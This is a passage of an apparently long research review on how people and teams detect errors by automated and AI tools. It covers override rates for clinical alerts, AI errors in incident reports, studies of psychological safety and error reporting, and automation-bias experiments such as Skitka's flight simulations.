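Both teams override the tool 10 percent of the time, but Team D overrides 80 percent of the wrong outputs and about 6 percent of the right ones, whereas Team E overrides 10 percent of each. Some common tests of over-reliance would not flag Team E. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several definitions of over-reliance, including accepting suggestions more often than the tool is accurate and accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones. Team E meets neither definition, because it accepts 90 percent of outputs from a tool that is right 94 percent of the time, and it accepts right and wrong outputs equally often.

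Even Team D could make more wrong decisions than a team that accepted every output. If every override of a right output produces a wrong decision, Team D makes 64 wrong decisions, 52 from those overrides and 12 from errors it missed. Accepting everything would have produced 60. Team D is still preferable if missing a critical patient is much worse than seeing a stable one too soon, as it usually is in triage, but the rates don't measure how harmful each kind of error is.

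Research on medication alerts, the warnings that appear when a physician orders a drug, shows the same problem in real data. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46 to 96 percent. In one intensive care study, physicians overrode 93 percent of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 89 percent of those overrides appropriate. In another study, physicians overrode 78 percent of alerts about dosing for patients' kidney function, and reviewers judged only 29 percent of those overrides appropriate. If those judgments hold for all the overrides, physicians inappropriately overrode about 10 of every 100 dose alerts and about 55 of every 100 kidney alerts, even though they overrode kidney alerts less often overall.

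Judging only overrides misses the cases in which someone wrongly followed an alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* sampled both followed and overridden alerts. It also found that many physicians who seemed to follow an alert later placed the same order again, which a log of only the first click would have missed, so the researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

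Acceptance has a further ambiguity, since a nurse who accepts the AI's ranking may have reached the same view before looking at it. Many experiments therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) both use measures built from the cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first:

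relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

If a nurse is initially wrong and the AI is right in 40 cases, and she switches to the AI's answer in 30 of them, her relative AI reliance is .75. If she is initially right and the AI is wrong in 10 cases, and she keeps her answer in 6 of them, her relative self-reliance is .60.

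These measures require people to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's answer, which many workplaces do not require. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used novices, so most of the evidence comes from people without professional knowledge of the task.

Researchers also use different denominators for error rates. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports that the AI misled people in 1.7 percent of the cases where they were initially correct. If those cases include ones where the AI was also right, and so could not have misled anyone, the rate will be much lower than one calculated only from cases where the AI was wrong.

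Reporting only one rate can make a harmful change look like an improvement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations from the AI made people more likely to accept both its correct and its incorrect recommendations. A researcher who tracked only how often people accepted correct recommendations would have concluded that the explanations helped.

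### AI errors in incident reports

Incident-reporting systems so far contain very little evidence on how often staff catch AI errors. For the *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the VA Office of Inspector General searched a safety-reporting system in the US veterans' health service. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI.

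Staff were certainly using the tools, and 79 of the 135 prompts they had shared in an internal app were for clinical work such as drafting notes. The inspectors also cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation with a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent, in which 44 percent of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At least one such error very likely occurred in the veterans' records.

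The reporting system had no category for AI, and the notes had no label saying that AI had helped write them. A safety manager might also file a case under what happened to the patient without mentioning the tool. The formula for reports therefore needs another factor here, the share of reports that identify the AI. If only one in six of Team B's 18 reports named the triage tool, an analyst searching for "AI" would find three. The department plans to add an AI category and to train staff to recognize and report such events.

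Pennsylvania facilities filed more than 300,000 reports in 2024, and the Patient Safety Authority found very few that described AI as a cause. In most of the AI-related reports it sampled, the AI had prevented or detected a problem, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. The exceptions included an AI that misread an image and a new monitoring program that sent so many notifications that staff were slow to identify an urgent finding.

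This does not show that AI catches people's errors more often than people catch AI's. When AI finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, there is an obvious human error to report. Jones suggested that when a clinician ignores a poor AI recommendation, it may seem an expected part of working with the tool rather than an event. Reports are therefore likely to leave out cases in which a person caught the AI's mistake.

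Regulators' data have other gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2010 and 2023 with a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of the reports. The database does not record how often devices are used, so nobody can tell whether those few were unusually faulty, widely used or made by companies that reported diligently. In 73 percent of the reports, it was unclear whether the person reporting was a health professional.

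Surveys can uncover errors that nobody reported. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, asked 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year. Thirty-one percent had, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey cannot give an error rate because it counted people rather than outputs. However, the many "unsure" answers suggest that much of the difficulty is in noticing errors.

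Some hospitals now let staff flag AI involvement in a safety report. Ratwani called MedStar's version "a weak solution" because staff may not connect a problem with the AI behind it. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller review, modeled on the meetings where surgeons discuss cases that went wrong, without assigning blame. Frontline staff would record what they gave the tool, what it produced, what a safe output would have been and what they did next. Investigators would add the model version and system logs where possible. Two reviewers agreed on how to classify all five example cases, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and nobody has yet tested the method in routine care.

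The proposed record also includes how the problem was discovered. Without that entry, an analyst cannot know whether a nurse caught the AI's error or the patient's deterioration revealed it.

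## Do teams with more psychological safety report more errors?

People who feel psychologically safer say they are more willing to report errors, but there is much less evidence that they actually report more. In a study of 54 Belgian nursing teams, teams with more psychological safety reported more treatment errors to their head nurses, but in a study of 47 workgroups at an American hospital, safer groups reported fewer. Most of this evidence comes from hospitals, and none of it comes from studies of automated systems.

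### What the largest meta-analysis measured

Frazier and colleagues pooled 117 studies, covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups, to estimate how strongly psychological safety is associated with other workplace factors. They analyzed individuals and groups separately.

| Outcome | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behavior | .62 | .52 |
| Information sharing | .52 | .50 |
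| Task performance | .43 | .29 |
| Voice | .31 | Too few studies |

These are correlations that the researchers adjusted upward, because random error in a questionnaire hides part of any relationship:

adjusted correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of safety scale × reliability of outcome scale)

The average observed correlation between psychological safety and learning behavior in groups was .42. If both questionnaires had an alpha of .82, as Edmondson's safety scale did, correcting for measurement error gives .42 / .82, or .51, close to the published .52. At the observed .42, safety scores account for about 18 percent of the variation in learning behavior between groups.

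Of the outcomes in the meta-analysis, learning behavior is the closest to error reporting because it can include discussing mistakes. But none of the outcomes was a count of errors, near misses or incident reports. Voice, which had a weaker link with psychological safety, meant suggesting improvements to work. A nurse might be willing to suggest a better handover form but not to admit giving a wrong dose.

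The pooled figures are probably too high as well. Only 13 percent of the correlations used measures from different sources, such as an employee's safety score and a supervisor's rating. Effects were 27 percent higher when both measures came from the same source at the same time than when they came from different sources at different times. Among individuals, the correlation with task performance was .40 when someone rated the performance and .07 when the measure was objective, such as course results. The type of measure made no detectable difference among groups, so the .07 may not apply to teams. Still, a strong correlation with a questionnaire about learning doesn't give good reason to expect an equally strong correlation with error counts.

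### Willingness to report

Appelbaum and colleagues (2016; abstract in *Residents and Safety Reporting*, Journal of Psychiatry Reform, 2017) surveyed 106 resident physicians in eight departments of an American teaching hospital. The residents rated their psychological safety and their intention to report adverse events. They also rated how much leaders invite and appreciate others' contributions (leader inclusiveness) and the status gap they perceived between senior and junior staff (power distance).

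Leader inclusiveness predicted psychological safety with a coefficient of .51, and psychological safety predicted the intention to report with a coefficient of .34 (95 percent confidence interval .18 to .49). The product of the two, .17, is the indirect effect of leader inclusiveness on intention through safety. Power distance had a negative indirect effect of −.09. The results fit Edmondson's view that people watch how their leader reacts. But the residents answered everything in one survey, so same-source bias could have inflated all of these figures, and the calculation assumes that leadership shapes safety, which in turn shapes intention.

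Findings from US veterans' hospitals were similar. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Psychological safety and error reporting within Veterans Health Administration hospitals* (2015), a summary of a study by Derickson and colleagues, a substantial minority of staff said they would not report an error, most often because they feared retaliation. Supervisors were more positive than frontline staff, so a hospital that surveyed only its managers would get an overly positive result.

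Willingness to report errors is a weak predictor of whether people report them. AHRQ PSNet summarizes a 2010 study in which resident physicians often discussed safety problems informally but rarely filed formal reports. In radiation oncology, Jung, Kim and Ratner found that physicians felt the most psychologically safe of the professional groups, yet groups that felt less safe were more likely to use the incident-reporting system. This does not show that psychological safety discourages reporting, because filing reports may be a more established part of some jobs. Nurses, for example, often report more incidents than physicians do.

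Two other studies reproduced in the Journal of Psychiatry Reform suggest that formal counts can miss many events. In a Danish emergency department, 98 nurses and 26 doctors who answered a questionnaire recalled 742 adverse events from the previous month, about six each. The researchers considered this further evidence of severe underreporting to the mandatory national system. In an American study, 185 physicians could report medication errors and near misses confidentially on handheld computers over 18 months, but the analysis included only 11 reports. The two studies counted different kinds of events, and the Danish count included missing documents, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a confidential channel alone does not bring in many reports.

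Some workplaces have no formal system for reporting errors. Montag, Kleinsorgen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Error Culture in Veterinary Medicine*, surveyed 205 veterinary support staff in German-speaking countries. Sixty-nine percent always or mostly felt safe speaking up about errors, and 76 percent said their team discussed errors openly, but only 5 percent knew of a structured reporting system. Teams without such a system might discuss every mistake well and still produce no reports for researchers to count.

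### What nursing teams reported

The best single study of actual reports is *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety* (Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues, 2012), which covered 54 nursing teams, each with a head nurse and at least three nurses. Nurses and head nurses put paper questionnaires in a sealed box or envelope to keep their answers anonymous, according to Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*. The researchers examined reported errors six months later.

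Teams with more psychological safety reported more treatment errors to their head nurses. Teams that scored higher on priority of safety, meaning how far a team puts safety protocols first, reported fewer. Both results would be expected if following protocols prevents errors and feeling safe leads people to report them.

The link between priority of safety and reported errors was stronger in teams with more psychological safety. Suppose that strict use of protocols cuts a team's errors from 20 to 10. If nurses report 80 percent of errors, reported errors fall from 16 to 8. If they report only 20 percent, reported errors fall from 4 to 2, and a head nurse could wrongly conclude that the protocols had achieved little.

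Teams gave safety higher priority and had more psychological safety when the head nurse's actions on safety matched her words. So leaders can both insist on protocols and welcome admissions of mistakes, although a low error count could tempt them to choose one over the other.

The study covered only nursing teams, and a later review describes its outcome as treatment errors that harmed a patient. The results may differ for near misses, since nobody else may ever learn of them. With 54 teams, a simple correlation has to reach about .27 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were .27, which is Frazier and colleagues' unadjusted average for safety and voice, a study this size would detect it only about half the time.

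### Nine studies of patient safety

In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) looked for quantitative studies linking psychological safety with objective patient-safety outcomes. After screening 573 titles and abstracts and reading 89 papers in full, they found nine. Eight were American, and 88 percent of the roughly 18,000 participants were nurses.

| Who took part | Outcome | Result for psychological safety |
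|---|---|---|
| 54 Belgian nursing teams | Treatment errors reported | More reported in safer teams |
| 47 workgroups in one US hospital | Medical errors reported | Fewer reported in safer groups |
| 78 radiation oncology staff | Willingness to report invented incidents | Safer staff more willing |
| 6,646 US veterans' health staff | Restraint and seclusion of psychiatric patients | Less restraint, more seclusion in safer units |
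| 658 US nurses | Occupational injuries or error reporting (the review gives both) | Significant, but in combination with leadership |
| 432 US nurses | Hospital infections and similar harms | No significant link |
| 73 US operating-room staff at the start | Errors reported during surgery | Safety scores did not change significantly |
| About 2,000 US veterans' hospital nurses a year | Recorded lapses in a safety checklist | No significant link |
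| 803 US hospital staff in 27 units | Timely medication records | No significant link |

Montgomery and colleagues count the first five as significant, but each needs qualification. The radiation oncology study asked people what they would do in five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker. Psychological safety mattered more the closer the imagined event came to harming the patient, so it may do least for minor near misses, which a hospital could learn from without a patient being harmed. The review's text and table disagree about what the study of 658 nurses measured. That study's title refers to occupational safety, which matches the table.

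The review also contradicts itself about Leroy and colleagues' study. It describes the relationship between psychological safety and reported errors as negative in one passage and positive in another. The original paper's abstract reports a positive relationship.

Brimhall and colleagues (2023) found the negative result among the 47 workgroups. It is probably not a chance result hiding a positive link, because low statistical power mostly produces nonsignificant results and rarely produces significant ones in the wrong direction. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that people in safer groups may discuss errors openly and so learn to avoid them. Leroy and colleagues thought something similar could happen in their teams, with reports rising at first and falling later as staff learned. Alternatively, staff may have settled mistakes among themselves and reported fewer. A count of reports cannot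 distinguish between these explanations, for the reasons familiar from Edmondson's 1996 study.

Researchers have interpreted the number of reported errors in opposite ways. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe tried to show that their measure of safety culture in nursing units was useful by linking it to fewer reported errors. Leroy and colleagues, however, regard a willingness to report more errors as part of a good culture. Asking staff directly about errors may help to show which interpretation fits a particular ward. In the Danish emergency department, staff who thought the patient-safety climate was poor recalled more adverse events, which suggests that a good climate can go with fewer errors even if it also brings more reports.

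### Restraint and seclusion

In the psychiatric study by Anderson and colleagues (2021), units with higher psychological safety used less physical restraint (holding or strapping a patient so that they cannot move freely) but more seclusion (confining a patient alone in a room). Clinicians regard seclusion as a last resort, so it can be hard to say which outcome is safer.

Units with more psychological safety used less restraint but more seclusion, so the two measures support opposite conclusions about whether safety protects patients. Anderson and colleagues suggest that staff may see seclusion as the less coercive way to manage a violent or disruptive patient, and that units with more safety therefore choose it over restraint. That is plausible, but the study did not establish it. The researchers compared units using existing records, and a unit with more violent patients could have both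 more frightened staff and more restraint. The study also measured how staff treated patients, not whether they reported errors.

Four of the nine studies found no significant link. One of them shows how small measurement decisions can hide a relationship, so its null result does not rule one out. Gilmartin and colleagues (2018) compared psychological safety in units with more and less than 5 percent recorded nonadherence to a checklist for inserting a central line, a tube placed in a large vein. They measured psychological safety with one survey item, and many nurses gave the neutral answer. They also thought that being observed might have improved the nurses' behavior, and that staff might have feared blame for recording a lapse.

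### Does feeling safe cause people to report?

Safety and reporting could be linked because reporting affects how safe people feel. A nurse who admits a mistake and gets a helpful response has a reason to feel safer afterwards, and one who is punished for it has a reason to feel less safe. Leroy and colleagues measured safety before they examined the errors, which makes this less likely to explain their result. But a team that already reported often could score high on safety in the survey and keep reporting often for the next six months. To rule that out, researchers would also have to account for how much each team reported before the survey.

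Psychological safety may also change quickly. Frazier and colleagues cite a study in which scores taken only six weeks apart correlated at .27. If scores change that much, a survey is an imprecise measure of how safe a team felt six months later, which would tend to weaken the link researchers observe.

Good management or adequate staffing could also lead to both psychological safety and more error reporting. A head nurse who plans shifts well may have a team that feels at ease and has time to fill in forms. An overworked unit could make more errors and report fewer of them. In the study with handheld computers, the physicians' workload was 36 percent higher around reported medication events. Few of the surveys discussed here can separate these influences.

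Frazier and colleagues tested whether psychological safety still predicted outcomes after they accounted for leadership. One outcome was citizenship behavior, meaning helpful conduct beyond the job description. Adding safety to the quality of a person's relationship with their leader raised the explained variance in this behavior by 5 percentage points, while adding that relationship to safety raised it by 10. When the researchers used trust in the leader or transformational leadership instead, safety added more than leadership did. So leadership does not seem to fully explain the connection between safety and behavior. The analysis did not include staffing or error reports.

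Newer research has not settled the question. Augusto, Pereira and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 sources in *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety*. Fourteen were quantitative, and most of them measured everything at a single point in time. The review did not assess the quality of its sources, and it concludes only that safety "may mediate" between leadership and outcomes such as incident reporting. In software teams, Manzoor and colleagues found links between safety and software quality, but they too call for studies that follow teams over time.

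National culture may also matter. Frazier and colleagues found a stronger link between psychological safety and learning behavior in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty (.77 versus .60). Belgium is one of those countries and the United States is not. This might help explain why Leroy and colleagues found more error reporting in psychologically safer teams in Belgium when several American studies found no link, but one Belgian study is far too little evidence to support that explanation.

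### Can there be too much psychological safety?

Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli argue in *The limits of psychological safety* (2023) that high levels of psychological safety can harm routine work. Across five studies, they report that performance rises with psychological safety up to a moderate level and then declines. They also report that collective accountability, a shared sense of being answerable for results, can reduce the decline.

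Cappelli explained the reasoning in Knowledge at Wharton's *The downside of psychological safety in the workplace*. People who feel very safe may believe that poor performance has no serious consequences, or they may neglect the routine parts of a job to focus on the few creative ones. Cappelli said a nurse, for example, should give medicine by the standard protocol every time. Managers should aim for "good enough" safety rather than try to maximize it.

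Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* gives a detailed critique. Psych Safety is a practitioner organization devoted to the subject, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objections are statistical. The first three studies used ratings of 474 employees in knowledge-based companies, 301 nurses and 365 employees in a biomedical start-up setting. The others covered 82 units and a retail chain, where the outcomes were secret shoppers' scores and revenue per hour.

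To test for a rise followed by a fall, researchers often fit a curve:

performance = a + b × safety + c × safety²

The curve can peak and then fall only if c is negative. According to Psych Safety, c was positive for six of the seven outcomes. Eldor and colleagues relied mainly on a more flexible method that estimates the slope at each level of safety. Where they report the level at which the slope turned negative, it was at or above the 97th percentile of safety. In a sample of 301 nurses, only about nine would be in that range. Psych Safety also says that the paper gives no statistical test of the downturn.

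Psych Safety's critique of the curve is persuasive, though it does not claim to have ruled out a decline. It considers the retail study the strongest of the five because the outcome data came from outside the stores. In stores with low accountability, more psychological safety went with worse service and lower productivity. This evidence comes from one chain and shows only a decline, not a rise followed by a fall, but it suggests that psychological safety may not help everywhere.

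None of the seven outcomes was an error count or a measure of reporting. If very high safety made some routine work sloppier, staff would make more mistakes and might also be more willing to admit them, and both changes would increase the number of reports their managers see.

Another possible downside of psychological safety is reduced effort. According to Psych Safety's *Slacking Off in Comfort*, Deng and colleagues (2019) proposed that psychological safety encourages speaking up and learning by lowering the fear of failure, but also lowers work motivation. They measured motivation by how much time people said they committed, with items such as always being the first to arrive and the last to leave. Someone could score low on these items and still check every dose carefully. The researchers attributed the lower motivation to reduced accountability, which they did not measure.

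### Accountability and cheating

The evidence doesn't clearly show that psychological safety helps whenever a team also has strong accountability. In *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations*, schools did best with high accountability and relatively low safety, not high levels of both. Eldor and colleagues predicted that accountability would reduce the harm from very high safety, but by Psych Safety's count the expected result was statistically significant for only one of the four outcomes they tested.

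For error reporting, Leroy and colleagues' results seem more relevant than either, since they measured reported errors. Their measure of priority of safety captures whether a team takes the rules seriously, though this is not the same as accountability. Priority of safety and psychological safety were related to reported errors in opposite directions. A hospital that raised psychological safety while neglecting protocols could get more reports because there were more errors to report.

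Psychological safety might also help a team agree to do something wrong. In *Thick as Thieves*, Pearsall and Ellis (2011) studied 126 teams. Formalistic teams, which judge actions by rules and duties, made fewer unethical decisions, while utilitarian teams, which judge actions by their consequences, made more. According to Frazier and colleagues' summary, highly utilitarian teams were more likely to cheat when their psychological safety was also high. Members may find it easier to suggest cheating when they expect nobody to think badly of them for it.

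The same could happen with errors. If a wrong dose did no harm, someone on a close team might suggest leaving it out of the records, and colleagues might agree that a report would help nobody. Pearsall and Ellis studied academic cheating, not unreported errors, and according to the British Psychological Society, they cautioned that such cheating has relatively low stakes. In the veterinary survey, 14 percent of staff said their team covers up errors, but Montag and colleagues did not examine whether those teams felt safe or afraid.

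By contrast, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Fostering Ethical Conduct Through Psychological Safety* describes workplace research in which employees with lower psychological safety observed more unethical conduct and were less likely to report it through effective channels. Both findings could be true if psychological safety makes it easier to report wrongdoing in most teams and easier to propose it in a few, depending on what members already think is acceptable.

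## Does psychological safety help teams notice an automated system's mistakes?

Researchers have not established whether psychological safety makes people more likely to notice an automated system's mistakes, because they did not measure it in the main experiments on automation errors. The results help explain why people miss a machine's mistakes and why a second person often fails to catch them, which gives some idea of what greater psychological safety could change.

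### The flight simulations of the 1990s

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran a series of experiments on automation bias in the 1990s. In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, those with a monitoring aid did much worse than those without one when the aid failed, but still scored better overall.

Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The students with the aid did better, and the scores for each type of event show how.

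| Correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events the aid handled correctly (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events it failed to flag (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Events on which it gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is the total minus the other two figures.) With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. If they had kept treating it the same way, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about 20 percent of events instead of 12. A tool can therefore raise overall scores while making people much worse at the cases it gets wrong.

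Afterwards, the students estimated that the aid had flagged 81 percent of events and given the right instruction 82 percent of the time, when the true figure for both was 94 percent. Although they underestimated the aid, they still followed most of its wrong instructions. So a questionnaire on trust in a tool may be a poor measure of whether people check it.

Students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the events made more omission errors (r = .44) and commission errors (r = .66). Students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds (r = −.35 and −.44). Skitka's summary states the opposite of what these correlations show. Since the students answered after the session, those who had relied on the aid may have been describing what they had done.

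### Two people did no better than one

Skitka then tested whether a second crew member would catch what the first one missed. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both they were responsible for monitoring. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

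The training varied too. Some crews were told that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others were told that they must. A third group learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

On average, crews missed 1.85 events and followed 3.25 wrong instructions, and neither figure differed significantly between one-person and two-person crews. The "Verify" prompt made no difference either. Only the training about the two kinds of error helped. Crews who had it followed 2.59 wrong instructions, against 3.84 after the standard training and 3.31 after being told that they must check, but they did not miss fewer events. A wrong instruction gives people a reason to look at the gauges, which they lack when the aid fails to report an event.

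The result for pairs is surprising. Missing 1.85 of 6 events is a miss rate of about 31 percent. If two people each missed events at that rate, independently of each other, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time (.31 × .31), and pairs would miss about 0.6 events. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment should have detected a gap that large, though not necessarily a small benefit. The two students were evidently missing many of the same events.

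Some of the commission errors could also have been failures to speak up, which matters for psychological safety. Only the pilot pressed buttons, so a co-pilot who saw that an instruction was wrong had to say so. Skitka counted button presses and nobody asked the co-pilots what they had noticed, so the results don't show whether a silent co-pilot had missed the mistake or had noticed it and kept quiet.

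The laboratory participants were students, but professional pilots in two-person crews made the same kinds of error in a companion study at NASA Ames. That study did not test pilots working alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

### Does accountability make people check?

Another way to get people to check an aid is to make them accountable for how they use it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias* with pilots who flew simulated flights in computerized cockpits. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

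*Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an abstract covering two concurrent experiments, reports the same link among students and commercial pilots. The pilot experiment may be the one reported in the other source, so the two sources should not count as three separate findings. Skitka's students who handed responsibility to the aid made more errors, which seems to fit the same pattern.

Feeling accountable may not have made these pilots check the gauges. A conscientious pilot is likely to do both, and the researchers found the link only by reanalysing the data after the planned comparison had shown no difference. Still, the contrast gives managers reason to doubt that a rule holding staff responsible for the AI's output will make them read it more carefully.

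When the pilots described how they had reached a decision, they also tended to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there. An honest person can therefore give a false account when a team debriefs after a missed error. Psychological safety may make people more candid in the debriefing, but it cannot correct their memory, so the team also needs the logs.

### Why a second pair of eyes may add little

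One explanation is that the second person is also busy with other tasks. Skitka's co-pilots had arithmetic to do, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes complacency as a problem of competing tasks. When a triage department assigns a second nurse to check the AI's rankings, that nurse usually already has patients.

A second explanation is that people try less hard when someone else shares the job, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which three-person groups watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone. Loafing is most likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when a partner seems to be doing well.

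An automated system can be that partner. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 blurred pictures of circuit boards for defects. Students had to move a small window across each picture to see it clearly, which let the researchers record how much of each board they had looked at. Half the students worked alone. The other half received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with its findings marked in red. The robot made no mistakes for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects.

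Students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.30. Yet the two groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area, around 90 percent. They also rated their own effort, performance and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues think the students who followed the robot were looking without really taking in what they saw.

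The effect needs replicating. The reported p value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual threshold of .05. The robot was also a prop that inspected nothing, although no student voiced doubt about it. If the result holds, supervisors would probably have trouble noticing the reduced attention, because the less attentive inspectors looked just as busy as the others and believed they were working just as hard.

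The third explanation is that two people can go wrong for the same reason. If both have seen that the aid raised no alarm, both have been told, in effect, that nothing is the matter. Suppose that 25 percent of the aid's silent failures escape anyone who relies on its screen, and that each person independently misses 8 percent of the rest. One person then misses

.25 + .75 × .08 = .31

and a pair misses

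.25 + .75 × .08² = .25

In this invented case, a second person cuts the misses from 31 percent to about 25 percent, whereas independent checking would cut them to 10 percent. Adding a third or fourth person barely reduces the misses further. To do better, the team needs someone who has not seen the aid's output or who has information the aid lacks.

### Which of these could a safer climate change?

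Psychological safety could make it easier for an overloaded nurse to admit that she has stopped checking the AI's rankings, and one of the seven items on Edmondson's scale is about asking for help. But psychological safety does not give anyone more time, so whether her admission improves error detection depends on whether someone is free to take over.

Psychological safety seems less likely to fix inattentive looking. Cymek's students felt responsible and thought they were doing well, so they saw nothing to admit and had no doubts to raise. Deng and colleagues proposed that feeling safe also makes some people less motivated. If so, it could make loafing a little worse, though nobody has shown this for monitoring a machine.

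A safer climate has the best chance of helping when team members share a source of error. It cannot make two people who read the same screen see different things, but it can affect whether someone with different information mentions it. The nurse who has the AI's ranking in front of her may have no doubts, while a porter who helped the man out of his car saw that he could barely stand. If the porter mentions this, the team can notice an error that no individual could have noticed alone. Frazier and colleagues linked psychological safety to information sharing, which suggests that such remarks are more common in safer teams.

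Psychological safety may also help over time, because a team that talks openly about the tool's past mistakes will learn where it tends to fail. Skitka's crews followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about automation errors. On that evidence, the benefit would be larger for wrong instructions than for alarms that fail to sound.

### Intensive-care teams and a ventilator

The closest thing to a study of how people speak up when working with an automated system comes from a Swiss hospital. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 45 four-person teams of intensive-care doctors and nurses diagnosing and treating a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition. Each team had an adaptive ventilator, which automatically adjusted the patient's breathing support using live readings. Everyone had worked with it for at least six months.

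Coders marked each time in the recordings that someone consulted the ventilator or a colleague, proposed a new hypothesis, or spoke up, meaning they contradicted what the team was saying or doing. Senior physicians separately scored how well each team treated the patient, and the researchers split the teams at the middle score.

They then examined which behaviors directly followed others. A z-value compares how often one behavior followed another with how often it would do so by chance. A value above 1.96 means the sequence was significantly more common than expected by chance, and a value below −1.96 means it was significantly rarer.

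| First behavior | Next behavior | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Consulting a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Consulting the ventilator | New hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting a colleague | New hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

Members of the better teams often challenged what the team was doing just after consulting the ventilator, and they did so more often than members of the other teams. In both groups, people rarely did this after consulting a colleague. The better teams did not speak up more often overall or consult the ventilator more.

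Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to contradict their team when the information comes from a machine, because they are less exposed if it turns out to be wrong. But they also warn that people might come to "hide behind the technology" and leave their own doubts unspoken when they have no reading to point to.

That explanation fits the idea of interpersonal risk, but the study did not test it, because psychological safety was not one of its variables. The instructors tried to make the training feel safe for every team, and the members had never worked together as a team before, so they had little shared history on which to base a belief about their team's safety. The sequences could also have occurred simply because an answer usually follows when someone asks a colleague a question. The analysis also pooled 9,850 events from people who were reacting to each other,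 which can inflate z-values.

The researchers also did not plant a fault in the ventilator. The teams were using a working machine to question each other, which is a different skill from questioning the machine. If the machine gave a wrong reading, the same habit could do harm, because a doctor who confidently passed it on might talk the team out of a correct diagnosis. The study is good evidence that a machine can prompt people to speak up, but it provides no evidence on whether they catch the machine's errors.

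### Groups advised by AI

Teams often make poor decisions because members discuss what they all know and leave out what only one of them knows. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile" task. Suppose three managers are choosing between suppliers A and B. All of them know that A is cheap, but each has heard of a different fault in its product. Each manager alone would choose A, and they would see that B is better only if they pooled the faults.

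Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave such a task to 215 people in 81 teams. Some teams had no AI, some had a ChatGPT-based assistant with all the relevant information, and some had an assistant that, like the human members, had only part of it. Teams whose assistant had all the information decided more accurately than teams without AI. Teams whose assistant had only part of it did not, and they tended to mistrust the assistant and spend their effort criticizing it.

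It is reassuring that the teams did not simply defer to a poorly informed assistant, but although they criticized it, they made no better decisions than teams without AI. The assistant's answers were also incomplete rather than deliberately wrong, so the experiment tested how teams pool information more than how they detect mistakes.

In a question-answering contest, *AI, Take the Wheel* found that teams failed to take correct advice in 3.9 percent of the cases where it could have helped them, so they missed good advice more often than bad advice misled them. When several AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.7 percent overall. When a team started with a wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, the team rejected correct advice from another AI in 64.5 percent of cases. AIs that agree may be wrong for the same reason, just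 as two people reading the same screen may be.

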